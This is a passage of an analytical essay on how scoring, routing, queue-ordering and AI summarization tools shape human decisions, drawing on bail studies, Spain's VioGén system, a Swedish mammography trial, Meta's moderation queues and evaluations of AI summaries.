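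A triage aid can become the decision-maker in practice for different reasons. One possible cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. A clerk with this bias might read an email that plainly describes a fraud and close it because its score is only 12. She might do the same without trusting the software if she has forty seconds per email, or if her manager blames her only for mistakes she makes when overriding the score.

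Fear of blame may lead bail judges to follow software recommendations. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the judge, who can presumably point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. Elections also seem to matter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, though the software almost certainly did not become more trustworthy in those weeks. If judges follow a score to protect themselves from blame, training them to be sceptical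 of software will probably do little.

*Alert fatigue* is a different problem, in which people stop responding to alerts because most of the earlier ones were false. A clerk with alert fatigue routinely overrides the software without reading its alerts, so the many overrides in the bank's records involve very little judgment.

### Four hours of reading, ten hours of alerts

Suppose a team has to find 20 real cases among 1,000. Its software flags 18 of them (90%) and also flags 98 of the 980 harmless cases (10%). About 16% of the 116 alerts are real, because harmless cases are so much more common than real ones.

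At five minutes each, the alerts take 9.7 hours to read. A reviewer with four hours can read 48.

| How the reviewer spends four hours | Real cases she can expect to find |
|---|---|
| 48 cases picked at random from all 1,000 | 1 |
| 48 alerts picked at random | 7 |
| The 48 highest-scoring alerts, if every real case outscores every false alarm | 18 |

The tool helps her a great deal, but it also largely determines what she finds. She decides 48 cases on their merits, and the score determines the outcome of the other 952, including two real cases that it never flagged. She could instead read all 116 alerts at about two minutes each, but that works only if two minutes is enough to recognize a real case.

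The best-known medical example is a model made by the American health-records company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and published the results in 2021. According to NHLBI, the American government's heart and lung institute, 2,552 of those stays involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 (67%), although it flagged 18% of all patients. Patient Safety Solutions reports that only 12% of the alerts were correct, so staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

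The model also ranked patients poorly. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that its AUC was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random scoring would give 0.5. The alerts also added little to what clinicians already knew. Only 7% of patients with sepsis were flagged by the model after being missed by clinicians.

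The dispute with Epic was partly about what counts as sepsis and when it starts. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong but calls its definition, which relied on billing codes, imprecise. The results come from one hospital system and predate Epic's 2022 overhaul of the model.

They also illustrate alert burden better than de facto delegation. Nurses and doctors see their patients whether or not an alert appears, so the patients in the 1,709 missed cases still had clinicians looking after them. A fraud team that opens only flagged emails has no other chance to catch the fraud its system misses.

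### Signs that the score is deciding

An organization can look for de facto delegation in its own records, but each sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What suggests delegation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Reviewers almost never depart from the score | The tool is usually right |
| Time per item | Reviewers spend seconds on files that take minutes to read | Most cases are obvious |
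| Reading depth | Reviewers see the score but don't open the file | The first screen contains all they need |
| Accuracy of overrides | Reviewers depart from wrong scores no more often than from right ones | Nothing in the file revealed the error |

The override rate is the easiest of these to calculate and to misread. In the example above, the tool is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 cases: 98 false alarms and two misses. A perfect reviewer with time to read everything would override those 100, for an override rate of 10%. Someone who overrides 100 cases at random has the same rate but corrects only about ten errors and adds about 90 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to about 180. With a tool that is wrong once in a thousand cases, the perfect reviewer's rate falls to 0.1%, which an auditor could easily mistake for rubber-stamping.

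It is therefore more useful to know whether reviewers override the score when it is wrong. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied this at a child-maltreatment hotline, where a technical fault had caused the software to show some call workers miscalculated scores. The workers' decisions had moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but the workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on the screen was wrong.

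### Judges who overrule the software

Angelova and colleagues provide the most careful evidence on overrides, from a study of bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. Software there scores each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommends release or detention. Judges generally decide from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasts less than five minutes.

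The judges overrode 18% of the software's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and more than half of those to detain, although the speed of their decisions might suggest that the software was in charge. The release rate fell by almost 14 percentage points at the cutoff where the recommendation switched from release to detention. Because this compares defendants just on either side of the cutoff, the recommendation probably caused most of the drop. The drop is an M of about 0.14 on Dahl's measure, whereas complete delegation would produce a drop of 100 points.

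To evaluate the overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges wouldn't look bad merely for releasing more people. Selective labels are a problem here too, but the court assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could use defendants whom lenient judges had released to estimate how similar defendants would have behaved if released.

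On average, overriding the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random, and only 10% beat the algorithm.

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the software about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told them apart by monitoring override rates. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the unskilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Unskilled judges were also more likely to detain a low-risk defendant after another defendant who was out on bail had been arrested for a serious violent offence.

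These estimates depend heavily on the method. Several versions of the researchers' main method gave similar results, but if they ignore the random assignment and assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The law in this city also gives bail judges one narrow aim, preventing missed court dates and new arrests. An official who must weigh several aims may have good reason to depart from a score that predicts only one of them.

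A rule that pushes judges to override the software more often would probably make bail decisions worse in this city, but banning overrides would stop the 10% of judges who improve on the software from doing so.

### Spain's domestic-violence scores

Spanish police everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country have used the VioGén software since 2007 to rate the risk that a woman who has reported violence will be attacked again. According to the New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), an officer interviewed the woman, looked at documents and other evidence, and answered 35 questions, such as whether the aggression had escalated in the last six months. Some answers, such as those indicating that the man was jealous or suicidal, counted for more. The software then rated the risk as negligible, low, medium, high or extreme. AlgorithmWatch's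 *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* reports that an interviewee declined to disclose the exact formula.

The rating affected how much protection a woman got, from occasional calls to a 24-hour guard, and set the deadline for her next assessment. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues list the limits under the earlier rules: 90 days for negligible risk, 60 for low, 30 for medium and seven for high. In Benalmádena in January 2025, a woman called Lina reported her former partner and received a "medium" rating. She died in a fire at her home three weeks later, before the follow-up was due, and police arrested the former partner, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

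Prosecutors and judges also receive the score, so it can influence their decisions. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later. Her family won a judgment against the state in 2020.

The police formally make the decision, and the official manual, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), describes the risk assessment as an aid to it. But officials told The New York Times that officers accept the rating about 95% of the time. The BBC traces that figure to a 2014 study, so it may not describe current practice.

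Even a current figure of 95% would be hard to interpret. The officer answers the questions, so her judgment and her mistakes can affect the rating before there is anything to override. Lobna Hemid's husband killed her in 2022 after a "low" rating. The police report noted that she was tired and wanted to go home, and neighbours said that nobody had interviewed them. Overriding more ratings would not have made up for the missing interviews.

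The most serious criticism of the system concerns the deaths. The newspaper found ratings for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them, and 55 of the ratings were negligible or low. Those ratings accounted for 56% of the deaths but 83% of active cases in 2024. On these figures, women rated medium or above were killed at nearly four times the rate of the others. The comparison is rough, because the deaths come from reports published between 2010 and 2022. It may also understate how well the ratings identify danger, since women with high ratings got more protection. The Interior Ministry says some killings took place more than a year after the first assessment or involved a different partner.

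Killings are also extremely hard to predict. By the ministry's count, 247 of the 814,000 women who had reported violence since 2007 were killed after an assessment. Suppose a much better tool gave its top rating to 1% of the women, and that group included all 247. About 97% of the group would still not have been killed, and the police would have had to guard more than 8,000 women over the period.

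Further non-fatal violence is far more common. About 14% of women rated "low" and 8% of those rated "negligible" reported more harm. The ministry points out that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to about 15% since 2007, but nobody can say how much of this large fall is due to the scores rather than to other work by the police and courts in those years.

It remains unclear how far VioGén decides for the police. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that there are no good answers on how officers use it. Eticas (2024), an organization that examines the social effects of technology, offered to carry out an internal audit of the system. The offer was not accepted, and in 2021 Eticas began an external audit using interviews and public records. A ministry official dismissed the result because Eticas did not have VioGén's data. That is a fair objection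 to the audit's figures, but only the ministry can supply the data.

Spain introduced a new version of the system, VioGén 2, in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). The trade union CCOO notes that the protocol abolishes the "negligible" risk level. Each of the four remaining levels carries compulsory protection measures.

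The distribution of ratings has hardly moved. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, gives the figures for 31 October 2026:

| Rating | Active cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 89,541 | 83.7% |
| Medium | 16,405 | 15.3% |
| High | 1,026 | 1.0% |
| Extreme | 20 | 0.02% |

*Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of VioGén in October because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating. The worst outcomes are rare, so a small share is not itself an error. But the ministry separately marks 14,037 cases as showing signs of potentially very serious or lethal violence, more than 13 times the number with a high or extreme rating. An officer who looked only at the four rating levels would miss most of those warnings.

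Better scores would still leave many women unprotected. Elia reports that partners or former partners had killed 47 women in 2026 by 23 November, and that only 13 of the women had previously made a complaint.

In November 2026, Spain's transparency council gave the interior ministry ten days to hand over records of technical faults in both versions, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema*. On 1 December, the interior minister announced a new assessment with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). The ministry prepared it after analysing dozens of killings and attempted killings, but Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the next government will have to put it into effect.

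### Delegation on purpose

Sweden's MASAI trial shows how an organization can deliberately give software part of a decision and test what is lost by doing so. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in breast-cancer screening. In the trial, according to Lund University, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this process or the normal one.

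In earlier results, the AI process cut the radiologists' reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But those results could not show how many cancers it missed. To measure that, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The count includes cancers in women whose images got a low score and were read by only one radiologist.

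HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, which overstates the evidence, because the difference is roughly 82 cancers against 93 and chance alone could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial tested whether the AI process was acceptably close to the normal one or better, and it was. According to epocrates, both processes correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the extra detection did not bring more false alarms.

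This is much stronger evidence than an override rate. If the marks on the images led some radiologists to trust the software too much, any cancers they missed as a result would show up among the interval cancers. But the trial tested the score and the marks together, so it can't show which of them helped. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the results support cutting the number of readers for low-scoring images from two to one, but not to zero.

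## How routing and queue order settle who decides, and when

Like the score in the Swedish mammography trial, software that routes or queues items can affect outcomes without rejecting anything, by changing who handles an item or how long it waits.

### One complaint, three possible deciders

Suppose a woman emails the bank's complaints office about her late father's account. The bank has charged its dormant-account fee for eight months while she waits for the legal papers she needs to close the account. Ticket-routing products differ, but her email would typically go through these steps:

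1. Classification. The software labels the email by subject. This one could plausibly be "fees" or "bereavement".
2. Priority. The label, the wording and perhaps the customer's value to the bank determine how urgent the ticket is and how soon someone should answer it.
3. Assignment. The software sends the ticket to a team, a person or a bot, depending on the subject, the language and who is free.
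4. Escalation. The ticket moves to someone with more authority if a set event occurs, such as a missed deadline or a request for a manager.
5. Automatic closure. The software closes the ticket if the customer does not reply within, say, three days.

If the label is "bereavement", the email goes to a specialist who knows that the bank waives this fee after a death, and she refunds all eight months. If the label is "fees", a generalist may check the price list, find the charge correct and offer to refund one month as a goodwill gesture. Or a bot may explain the fee and ask whether that helped. The woman has no patience with bots and doesn't answer, so the software closes the ticket.

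The bank would record the complaint as resolved in all three cases. Nobody at the bank decided to refuse her a full refund, and the specialist who would have granted it never learned that she had written. Escalation could correct the wrong label, but mostly for customers who know to ask for a manager.

Who handles a simple request may hardly matter. Meta (2026) has introduced an AI assistant on Facebook and Instagram for account problems such as updating a password, and someone locked out at midnight would probably rather use it than wait until nine for a specialist. The choice of handler matters when a case needs unusual knowledge or authority that only some staff have.

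Meta's content moderation teams have had different powers. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that software routes posts to reviewers with the right subject knowledge and language. But in 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, found that the reviewers who knew a region's language could not apply certain exceptions, such as leaving up a rule-breaking post because it is newsworthy. A central team could apply them but depended on translations. An ordinary user's newsworthy post could come down because it never reached the central team. Cross-check, Meta's programme of extra review, brought only about 0.01% of the content marked for enforcement to reviewers who could apply these exceptions.

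### How a short delay becomes a long one

When someone handles an item can matter as much as who handles it. For example, a pregnant woman wanted her parents in Canada for the birth, so a decision after the birth would have been too late.

Suppose a team handles ten items an hour, so that each takes six minutes on average. Urgent items arrive at five an hour and fill half the team's capacity. Other items arrive at 4.5 an hour, which brings the total load to 95%. The team always takes the oldest urgent item next, and turns to the others only when no urgent item is waiting. Queueing theory gives the average wait before work on an item begins:

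W_urgent = R / (1 − ρ_u)

W_other = R / ((1 − ρ_u) × (1 − ρ))

Here ρ is the total load (0.95) and ρ_u is the load from urgent items (0.5). R is the average time a new arrival waits for the team to finish the item in hand. The team is busy 95% of the time, and when it is busy it needs another six minutes on average to finish that item, so R is 5.7 minutes. Urgent items wait 5.7 ÷ 0.5, or about 11 minutes. The others wait 20 times as long, 3.8 hours, because only the 5% of capacity that is spare reduces their backlog.

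If three more non-urgent items arrive in each eight-hour day, the load rises to 99%. Urgent items then wait about 12 minutes, but the others wait 19.8 hours, or about two and a half working days. A manager who tracks only the response time for urgent items would barely notice the change.

If the load goes above 100%, urgent items still wait about 12 minutes, while the wait for the rest keeps growing until the overload ends. Eventually someone closes the oldest tickets in bulk, or the customers give up. No rule excluded these items, but they end up much like the reports that public agencies never open.

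Marking some items "urgent" also makes all the others wait longer. If an administrator widens the definition of "urgent" so that urgent items fill 70% of capacity, and the total load stays at 95%, urgent items wait 19 minutes and the others wait 6.3 hours.

The formula assumes that items arrive at random at a steady average rate, that handling times are exponential (many short ones and a few long ones) with the same average for both groups, and that the team never interrupts work in progress. It gives long-run averages and treats the team as one worker who handles ten items an hour. Waits would be somewhat shorter if several people worked in parallel at the same load, and longer if complaints arrived in bursts, as they do after a payment system fails. The wait in a real office is unlikely to be exactly 19.8 hours, but waits should still rise very steeply as spare capacity runs out, almost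 entirely for the items at the back.

### What moderators read first

Facebook's moderators once worked mostly on reports, in the order they arrived. By 2020, software was ranking the posts for them, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020). Meta says it made the change because moderators had spent too much time on reports of mild or plainly acceptable posts. It says posts are now ranked mainly by how much harm they could do, how quickly people are sharing them and how likely they are to break the rules.

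That is a good reason, but the factors can conflict. A threat against a teenager, posted in a group of twelve classmates, is severe but barely spreads. Meta's description gives no weights, so an outsider can't tell whether such a threat would come before a mildly offensive post with a million views. Not every report reaches a person, either. If the software determines that it can assess the post itself, it acts or declines to act without human review.

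TikTok's software checks videos before they appear. It removes clear violations and sends doubtful videos to moderators, according to the company's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which covers the second half of 2025. Moderators also handle appeals and the more complex user reports, and the software may send them videos with many views. A moderator may therefore never see a video that the software wrongly passes and few people watch, unless somebody reports it.

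The filing does not explain which of these videos moderators see first. In March 2026, a whistleblower who worked in trust and safety at TikTok gave the BBC some evidence on this. MyJoyOnline, which carried the story, reports that TikTok had prioritized some fairly trivial cases about politicians over several involving harm to teenagers. In one of the political cases, someone had mocked a political figure by comparing them to a chicken. According to Arise News' *Meta TikTok Put Engagement Ahead of Safety Exposing Users to Harmful Content*, the whistleblower said the company wanted to keep a "strong relationship" with political figures. The BBC saw internal dashboards, which are better evidence than recollection. But a few cases chosen by a critic can't show how often this happened, and the explanation of the motive is the whistleblower's own.

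In January 2025, Meta announced that it would focus automated detection on illegal and severe content and generally wait for a user's report before acting on lesser violations, so that it would remove fewer posts by mistake. Lesser violations that nobody reports therefore usually no longer enter the queue. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* acknowledges that violent and graphic content became more common on Facebook because of its changes to reduce mistakes, and that the company then took steps to limit the increase.

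In 2026 Meta began to move much of its content review from people to AI. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes a gradual move to "AI-first enforcement", in which people keep the most complex and high-impact decisions, such as final appeals against the loss of an account. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had already taken over half of all requests for human review. Meta planned for them to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

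The models may well be better moderators on average. In Meta's internal tests, they made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Some employees complained that the company was moving too fast and lacked adequate measures of performance, and that the models blocked harmless posts. Meta rejects all of these complaints.

Better average accuracy would not determine which mistakes a person gets to correct. On its page, Meta promises an appeal to users whose posts or accounts it acts against, but mentions none for someone who reports a threat and is wrongly told that the post can stay. Mistaken removals therefore have a clearer path to human review than mistaken decisions to leave a post up.

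### Meta's two queues for possible mistakes

Meta's cross-check programme, which the Oversight Board examined in 2022, was meant to prevent mistaken removals. The Board reported that Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would have produced a million mistakes daily.

At the time, one of the programme's two queues was for posts by users on special lists, who included politicians, journalists and valuable advertisers. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* reports about 660,000 listed users and organizations in October 2021. Until September 2020, most employees could add names to the lists. If a first check found that a listed user's post broke the rules, the post stayed up until further reviewers confirmed the finding.

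Other users' posts could enter a second queue if a program called the cross-check ranker gave them high priority, based partly on the chance of a mistake and the expected audience. Regional reviewers had to review the listed users' posts first and read the second queue in whatever time was left. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, it "timed out" and Meta carried out the original decision, such as removal.

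The Oversight Board found that decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days for users in the United States and about 17 for those in Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days. Meta said the posts with longer waits were ones it had classed as low in severity, but severe posts could also wait. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the Brazilian footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without consent. According to an internal review quoted by The Guardian, people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta removed it. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog.

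Delay helped listed users because their posts stayed up during the days when they drew most of their views. For everyone else, a long enough delay meant removal without a second reading. The effect of delay depended on what happened to a post during the wait and what happened when time ran out, much as the power of Romer and Rosenthal's budget officials depended on the fallback.

Reviewers reversed the first decision on about 80% of the posts they read in the second queue, according to figures from February 2022, and on about 70% that spring. The Board concluded that Meta was very probably removing many acceptable posts when they timed out. This seems right, although the share of mistakes among the unread posts may have been lower than 70%, because the ranker was designed to put likely mistakes first.

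The Board made 32 recommendations, and Meta promised to clear the listed users' backlog. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, Meta reported that it had done so. For 90% of the cases created in the first half of 2023, the time to a final resolution was 96% shorter than in the second half of 2022. This figure leaves out the other 10% of cases, which could include the slowest.

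A backlog can also disappear without anyone reading more items. In its reply to the Board, Meta said it avoids a backlog in the second queue by falling back on the earlier decision after a certain time. It said it would explore doing the same for listed users when volumes surged. Judging a queue by its length therefore also requires knowing how many items left it unread.

Meta later widened the programme. In late 2024 it moved regional teams to the final layer of review, and it acknowledged that this left them no capacity to look regularly for new people who qualified for the lists. *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2025) describes consultations in March 2025 about covering more users, which led to more investment in a system that can send a case to several reviewers and follow the majority.

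### If someone has to come last

A defender of strict priority can reply that somebody must come last, and it may as well be the person with the least urgent problem. The arithmetic partly supports this, because if all items take equally long to handle on average, reordering them can only move waiting from some people to others, not reduce the average wait.

The table shows the team that handles ten items an hour under different rules. Under the ageing rule, every item gains priority as it waits, and urgent items gain it ten times as fast. The last row shows the staff split into two separate teams with equal spare capacity.

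| Rule | Urgent, 95% load | Others, 95% load | Urgent, 99% load | Others, 99% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 11 minutes | 3.8 hours | 12 minutes | 19.8 hours |
| First come, first served | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 9.9 hours | 9.9 hours |
| Lottery | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours | 9.9 hours | 9.9 hours |
| Ageing | 30 minutes | 3.5 hours | 2.0 hours | 18.0 hours |
| Two separate teams | 3.8 hours | 3.8 hours | 19.8 hours | 19.8 hours |

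First come, first served is easy to explain and hard to manipulate, but it makes a suicide threat wait behind spam. LinkedIn stopped using this order in its moderation queue in 2023 because reviewers spent much of their time on posts that broke no rule, and violations that arrived behind such posts took longer to find, according to company statements quoted in Search Engine Journal. Social Media Today reports that LinkedIn's new model decided about 10% of the queue automatically and cut the average time to catch a violation by about 60%. Harmless posts presumably waited longer, which matters much to the people who wrote them only if the posts are hidden in the meantime.

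A lottery has the same average wait as first come, first served, but individual waits vary more. At 95% load, their standard deviation rises from 2.0 to about 3.3 hours. A lottery is therefore a poor choice if the team will get to everything anyway, but it makes more sense if some items will go unread. Suppose five urgent and seven other items arrive each hour and the team can still read only ten. It could read every urgent item and draw lots among the rest, giving each a five-in-seven chance. A ranking would leave out the same kinds of item every time. The organization can also learn what it is missing from a lottery, because the items drawn are a fair sample of those left unread.

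Ageing stops new arrivals from pushing an old item back forever. In the table, at 95% load, it shortens the wait for non-urgent items by about 18 minutes and lengthens the wait for urgent ones by 19 minutes. At 99% load, urgent items wait two hours, which could be unacceptable for threats of violence. Ageing is sensible for an appeal by someone locked out of an account, who suffers more the longer the appeal takes. It works less well for viral posts, because it would send reviewers to old material that most viewers have already seen.

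Reserved capacity does badly in the table because each team sits idle at times while the other has a backlog. Urgent items wait 3.8 hours and the others gain nothing. A better version reserves some time for non-urgent items but releases it when none are waiting. This is most useful in a surge. If urgent items come in at ten an hour, strict priority leaves no time for anything else. Reserving time for one non-urgent item an hour lets eight through each working day, but the urgent backlog grows by one item an hour.

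The Board had asked Meta to consider a reserve of this kind, so that reviewers who could apply every exception would spend some of their time on posts the ranker had selected. It also asked Meta to stop automatically putting listed users first. Meta accepted both recommendations only in part. It promised to explore letting more reviewers apply exceptions, which would help ordinary users if it happened, but it did not promise those users a fixed share of any reviewer's time.

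For most offices, strict priority for a small and narrowly defined urgent group seems defensible, provided that the remaining items gain priority as they wait or enter a lottery, and somebody checks what expires unread. Someone must come last in any order, but how long they wait also depends on the number of staff. At 99% load, adding enough staff to handle 11 items an hour instead of ten would cut the non-urgent wait from 19.8 hours to 1.5, and urgent items would wait less too. No change of order in the table comes close to that. In cross-check, Meta decided how many reviewers each market got, and so how many ordinary users' posts would time out before anyone read them again.

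## AI assistants that choose and summarize what leaders read

An organization that cannot hire more readers can give its existing readers less to read. AI assistants now do this by summarizing long documents, email threads and public comments, so an executive or official may read one page instead of several hundred.

Unlike a ranked list, a summary may give no sign that anything is missing. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a summary can be accurate but incomplete. Omissions are harder for a reader to catch than false statements, because there is nothing on the page to check.

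### Four errors in one briefing memo

Suppose the bank's head of complaints sends the chief executive a twelve-page memo about a new chatbot. It makes four main points:

- In a six-week trial at two branches, the chatbot resolved 70% of complaints from customers under 40 on the same day. Staff managed 55% for similar customers.
- Half of the customers over 70 gave up before they got an answer.
- The bank's lawyers think that letting the chatbot close bereavement cases may break the regulator's rules.
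- The head of complaints wants a longer trial before the bank decides whether to use the chatbot everywhere.

The chief executive's assistant condenses the memo to this:

> The new chatbot resolves complaints faster than staff. It settled 70% of them on the same day, compared with 55%. Some older customers may need extra support. The head of complaints proposes building on these results with a longer trial.

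*Omission* means leaving out something the reader needs. Here the lawyers' warning has gone.

*Emphasis* is the prominence a summary gives to each point. In the example summary, speed comes first and takes up two of the four sentences, while the customers who gave up are covered in one vague sentence.

*Overgeneralization* means stating a claim more broadly than the source does. Here, the summary turns a result for customers under 40, at two branches over six weeks, into a general claim about the chatbot.

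*Framing* is wording that makes the same facts look better or worse. The head of complaints asked for a longer trial because of doubts, but the phrase "building on these results" makes the request sound like an endorsement.

A chief executive who read only this might well approve a national launch. She could catch the overgeneralization by asking which customers took part, but nothing in the four sentences would prompt her to ask about the lawyers.

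### How an inbox assistant works

Google described one such product, AI Inbox, when it announced new Gmail features in January 2026. Products differ, but an assistant of this kind typically works in four steps:

1. Retrieval. The software collects the material it has access to, such as emails and files. It misses a warning that someone gave by phone.
2. Priority rules. The software works out which messages matter most. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, AI Inbox identifies a user's "VIPs" from signals such as whom they email often, who is in their contacts and what their messages suggest about relationships.
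3. Condensation. Gmail can reduce an email thread with dozens of replies to its key points, and AI Inbox lists tasks and groups other updates by topic.
4. Suggested reply. Gmail drafts a response in the user's own style, which the user can edit or send.

The priority rules favour people the leader already deals with. A junior engineer who writes to the chief executive for the first time about a safety fault may have none of the signals that mark a VIP. A deadline in the message might still raise its priority, since Google's examples of urgent items include a bill due tomorrow. Google doesn't explain in the announcement how the software weighs these signals against each other.

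Suggested replies let the assistant influence what a leader writes as well as what she reads. If she reads only the summary of a message and sends the suggested reply unchanged, the software has written both the text she read and the text she sent.

A leader who uses Gmail's AI Inbox can still look at every message. A Google vice-president told reporters that the traditional inbox would remain and that users could switch AI Inbox on and off, according to TechBriefly's *Google introduces AI Inbox to organize Gmail tasks and updates* (2026). The product therefore has no strict cutoff, but a leader who never switches back sees only what AI Inbox shows. Google opened AI Inbox to more paying subscribers in May, as Android Authority's *Gmail's fancy AI Inbox is coming to more users* (2026) reports. The examples are mostly domestic, such as dentist appointments and soccer practice, so they reveal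 little about how executives use it.

There is better evidence that officials use such tools. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that 5,330 officials used Redbox, the government's own assistant, at its peak. Redbox summarized long documents and drafted briefing notes, among other things. The government has stopped developing it because commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot now offer officials similar help.

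### How often summaries go wrong

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without a number or a word such as "many", put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action.

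Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the models' summaries contained one, first after a simple request and then after a request that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |

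Asking for accuracy made three of these four models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training may reward answers that sound confident and widely useful, but they did not test this.

Several models summarized 100 medical articles that experts had already summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'.

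Some of the broad conclusions could mislead a doctor. One trial found that, over 26 weeks, a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". But the test also counts a change from "was associated" to "is associated", which few readers would notice, so the percentages overstate how often a summary would lead someone to a worse decision. Newer models have also replaced the ones in the study.

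Overgeneralization can also come from the text the assistant retrieves. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of research articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. An assistant that can open only the abstract may summarize it faithfully and still give a leader too much confidence in the result.

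In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people rate human summaries alongside those of five more recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5) without knowing which was which. The raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than humans on coherence. A leader who trusts a summary because it reads smoothly is therefore relying on a quality in which these two models outscored humans.

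In AI summaries of medical records, omissions seem to be a bigger problem than inventions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and five invented statements. The gap was much smaller in another evaluation, where 47% of GPT-4's emergency-department summaries had omissions and 42% had inventions.

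Lin and colleagues built software to find omissions in AI summaries of patients' notes. They trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would have covered in the summary. A language model then checks whether an AI summary covers the most important of these sentences. In a test on 25 summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, two doctors each reviewed the ten most likely omissions in each summary. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful.

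That is a lot to leave out of one summary, although the count would be lower if both doctors had to agree, and doctors' own summaries leave things out too. The check costs 13 cents or less per summary, so a hospital could afford to run it on every one. But the model learned what matters from what doctors used to include. If they habitually left out a kind of symptom, the model would probably not flag its absence.

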